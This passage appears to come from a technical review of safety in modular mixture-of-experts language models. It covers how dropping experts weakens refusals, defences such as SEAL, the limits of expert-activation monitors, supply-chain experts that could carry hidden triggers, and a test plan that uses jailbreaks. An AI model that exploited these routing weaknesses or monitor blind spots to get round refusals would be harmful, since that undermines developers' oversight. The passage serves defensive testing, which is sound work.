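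SEAL reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and lowered the average score on five capability tests by at most 1.4%. Combined with a defence that acts on the router, it cut the success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. Meng and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, so routine expert pruning still needs its own test. Dropping some routed experts will also change the vectors received by a shared expert that was trained alongside all of them.

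EMO has a shared expert, and GRAM's core block plays a similar role, so either could in principle use a method like SEAL. OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b have no shared experts.

A developer who uses one fixed subset can more simply restore refusals by repeating the safety training after dropping the experts. But the REX results showed that further training, even on harmless text, can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone, so the developer has to test for the withheld knowledge again afterwards.

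### Excluding content and watching which experts run

Wang and colleagues suggest two safety uses for EMO. A service for children could leave out the experts associated with spam, gambling or adult content. Developers could also monitor which experts run and look more closely at, for example, a mathematics answer that relied heavily on experts for creative writing or low-quality web pages.

Dropping experts to remove a model's gambling content, or to remove adult content for a children's service, has been proposed as future work, but neither has been tested. A developer would first have to find experts that handle gambling and little else. The children's service needs to recognise adult content to turn a conversation away from it, and removing the experts could weaken that ability as well as the ability to write such content.

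*Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability* (2026) reports that routers in ordinary MoEs respond to demographic content, such as mentions of particular groups of people. Yet changing the routing didn't control stereotypes in the models' text, because the same groups of experts held both the bias and ordinary knowledge. EMO separates subjects better than an ordinary MoE, but stereotypes can appear in text on any subject, so this separation may not isolate them.

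Monitoring has a similar limit, because EMO's experts group by topic and harm often depends on intent. Questions about the same overdose from a pharmacist and a poisoner would probably use much the same experts. False alarms are also a problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags half of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It would then raise about 200 false alarms for every harmful request it caught. The monitor could help select requests for a stronger classifier to check, but its flags alone couldn't justify blocking users.

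Monitoring could be more useful for detecting prompts that don't suit the loaded experts. The router needs only one row of numbers per expert, so a developer could keep the rows for dropped experts and calculate how much weight those experts would have received. A large share would suggest that the prompt is about a subject they handled. Dropping experts changes the input vectors of later routers, so a developer would have to check how reliable this signal is.

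### Recognising harm in a missing subject

A model without a virology module might not recognise that a virology request is dangerous. Rathi and Radford tested a harmless version of this problem. They took chat models with 1.8 billion parameters, some of which had never learned medicine, and trained them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

The model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens refused about twice as many new health questions as an unfiltered model, but didn't noticeably refuse more ordinary questions. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed did much worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

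Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeds because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In further tests that support this, filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A reduced model might therefore learn to refuse all virology questions, but not to refuse a weapon maker's while answering a student's.

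The poor result with document filtering may be more relevant to modular models. FlexOlmo assigns whole documents to experts and GRAM labels whole batches of text, so neither hides individual virology words from the rest of the model. But the general text still mentions viruses, which might help the model recognise the subject. Only a refusal test on the version without the module can settle this.

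A reduced model that fails to refuse may still mislead ordinary users, even if it lacks the knowledge to help a weapon maker. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, including one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. The safe behaviour is for the model to say that it can't help with the subject. A company that hosts the model can also use a separate classifier, trained on the subject, to recognise dangerous requests.

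### Experts that outsiders contribute

FlexOlmo lets hospitals and companies add experts without showing anyone their data. This protects privacy, but the developer can't search the data for harmful examples. Meng and colleagues' threat model includes a similar danger, where someone in the supply chain fine-tunes an open-weight model on harmful requests and answers.

Contributors can also damage safety behaviour by accident, for example by fine-tuning an expert on a large set of technical answers that contains no refusals. The full EMO model improved when its developers put separately fine-tuned experts back, but the procedure does not guarantee that a replacement leaves safety behaviour unchanged.

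FlexOlmo limits a contributor to one expert and its router row. That expert's output still feeds into all later layers, so its influence depends on how often the router picks it. A developer can measure how often that happens on general text and on harmful requests, and use FlexOlmo's negative bias to reduce it. BAR gives contributors more influence because it averages some of their changes into the weights that all subjects share.

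The developer should run the same refusal test before and after adding an expert. An expert that behaves badly only after a rare phrase could still pass, so the developer also needs to know who contributed it. Modularity makes a mistake easier to undo, especially in FlexOlmo, where the developer can delete the expert.

Experts that are safe separately may not be safe together. Seven optional experts allow 128 combinations, including the one with no optional experts, and a developer who lets users choose freely has to consider all 128.

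### How many versions need testing

A model with n modules that can each be on or off has 2ⁿ versions. GRAM's four modules give 16 versions, and twenty modules would give more than a million. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that testing a model on 1,416 requests (472, each in three forms) takes minutes on one graphics card. Testing all 16 GRAM versions on the same requests would take 22,656 replies, which is easily feasible.

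Choosing experts freely makes complete testing impossible. EMO has 127 routed experts per layer, and the number of ways to keep 32 of them is

$$\binom{127}{32} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{30}$$

This is the count for a single layer. If each layer can keep a different set, a model with 16 such layers has more than 10⁴⁸⁰ versions.

Most developers will serve only a few fixed subsets, and can test each one. The large number of possible subsets matters when a program picks a new subset for each prompt, because the developer can then test only a sample. If the developer tests 300 subsets drawn at random from those the program uses, and all of them pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the subsets in use would fail. At ten minutes per subset, the 300 tests would take 50 hours.

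Even a failure rate below 1% leaves a risk, because users choose the prompts and can keep trying until they find a subset that fails. It would be safer to let the program choose only from a short list of subsets that have all passed testing.

### A test plan

1. **List every version that users will receive.** Record which experts it keeps in each layer, how many run per token, how it rescales their weights and how many bits it uses. Treat a change to any of these as a new version.

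2. **Test whether the withheld capability has gone.** Use open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, and include neighbouring subjects to measure unwanted damage. If outsiders will be able to download the weights, fine-tune the reduced model on harmless text and on a small amount of text about the withheld subject, then test again.

3. **Compare refusals request by request.** Give the full and reduced models the same harmful requests, both plain and inside several published jailbreaks. Cover the withheld subject, the subjects that remain and every language the product supports. Add conversations with several turns, since SafeStart's tests had only one.

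4. **Decide in advance how large a rise is acceptable, and use enough requests to detect it.** Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a margin of three percentage points. If a fraction d of the replies change label in either direction, the margin of error for n requests is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

When there is little net change, narrowing the 95% margin of error to three percentage points takes about 430 requests if a tenth of the replies change, and about 1,070 if a quarter do.

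5. **Run the full model several times.** The differences between its own runs show how many replies change by chance.

6. **Have people read the replies that changed.** Use two automated judges for the whole set, and ask people who don't know which version wrote each reply to label those that turned safe or harmful. Count partial answers separately.

7. **Check harmless requests too.** A reduced model can seem safe because it refuses everything or writes nonsense. Include innocent questions about the withheld subject, and record whether the model admits that it can't help or invents an answer.

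8. **Compare with a random subset of the same size.** If the random subset loses its refusals as well, the model probably needs more experts or new safety training. If only the chosen subset loses them, the calibration text is the first thing to check.

9. **Repair the version and repeat the whole test.** The developer can add refusals to the calibration text, keep more experts, or repeat the safety training on the reduced model. Each of these can change what the model knows as well as what it refuses, so the test for the withheld capability has to be part of the repeat.
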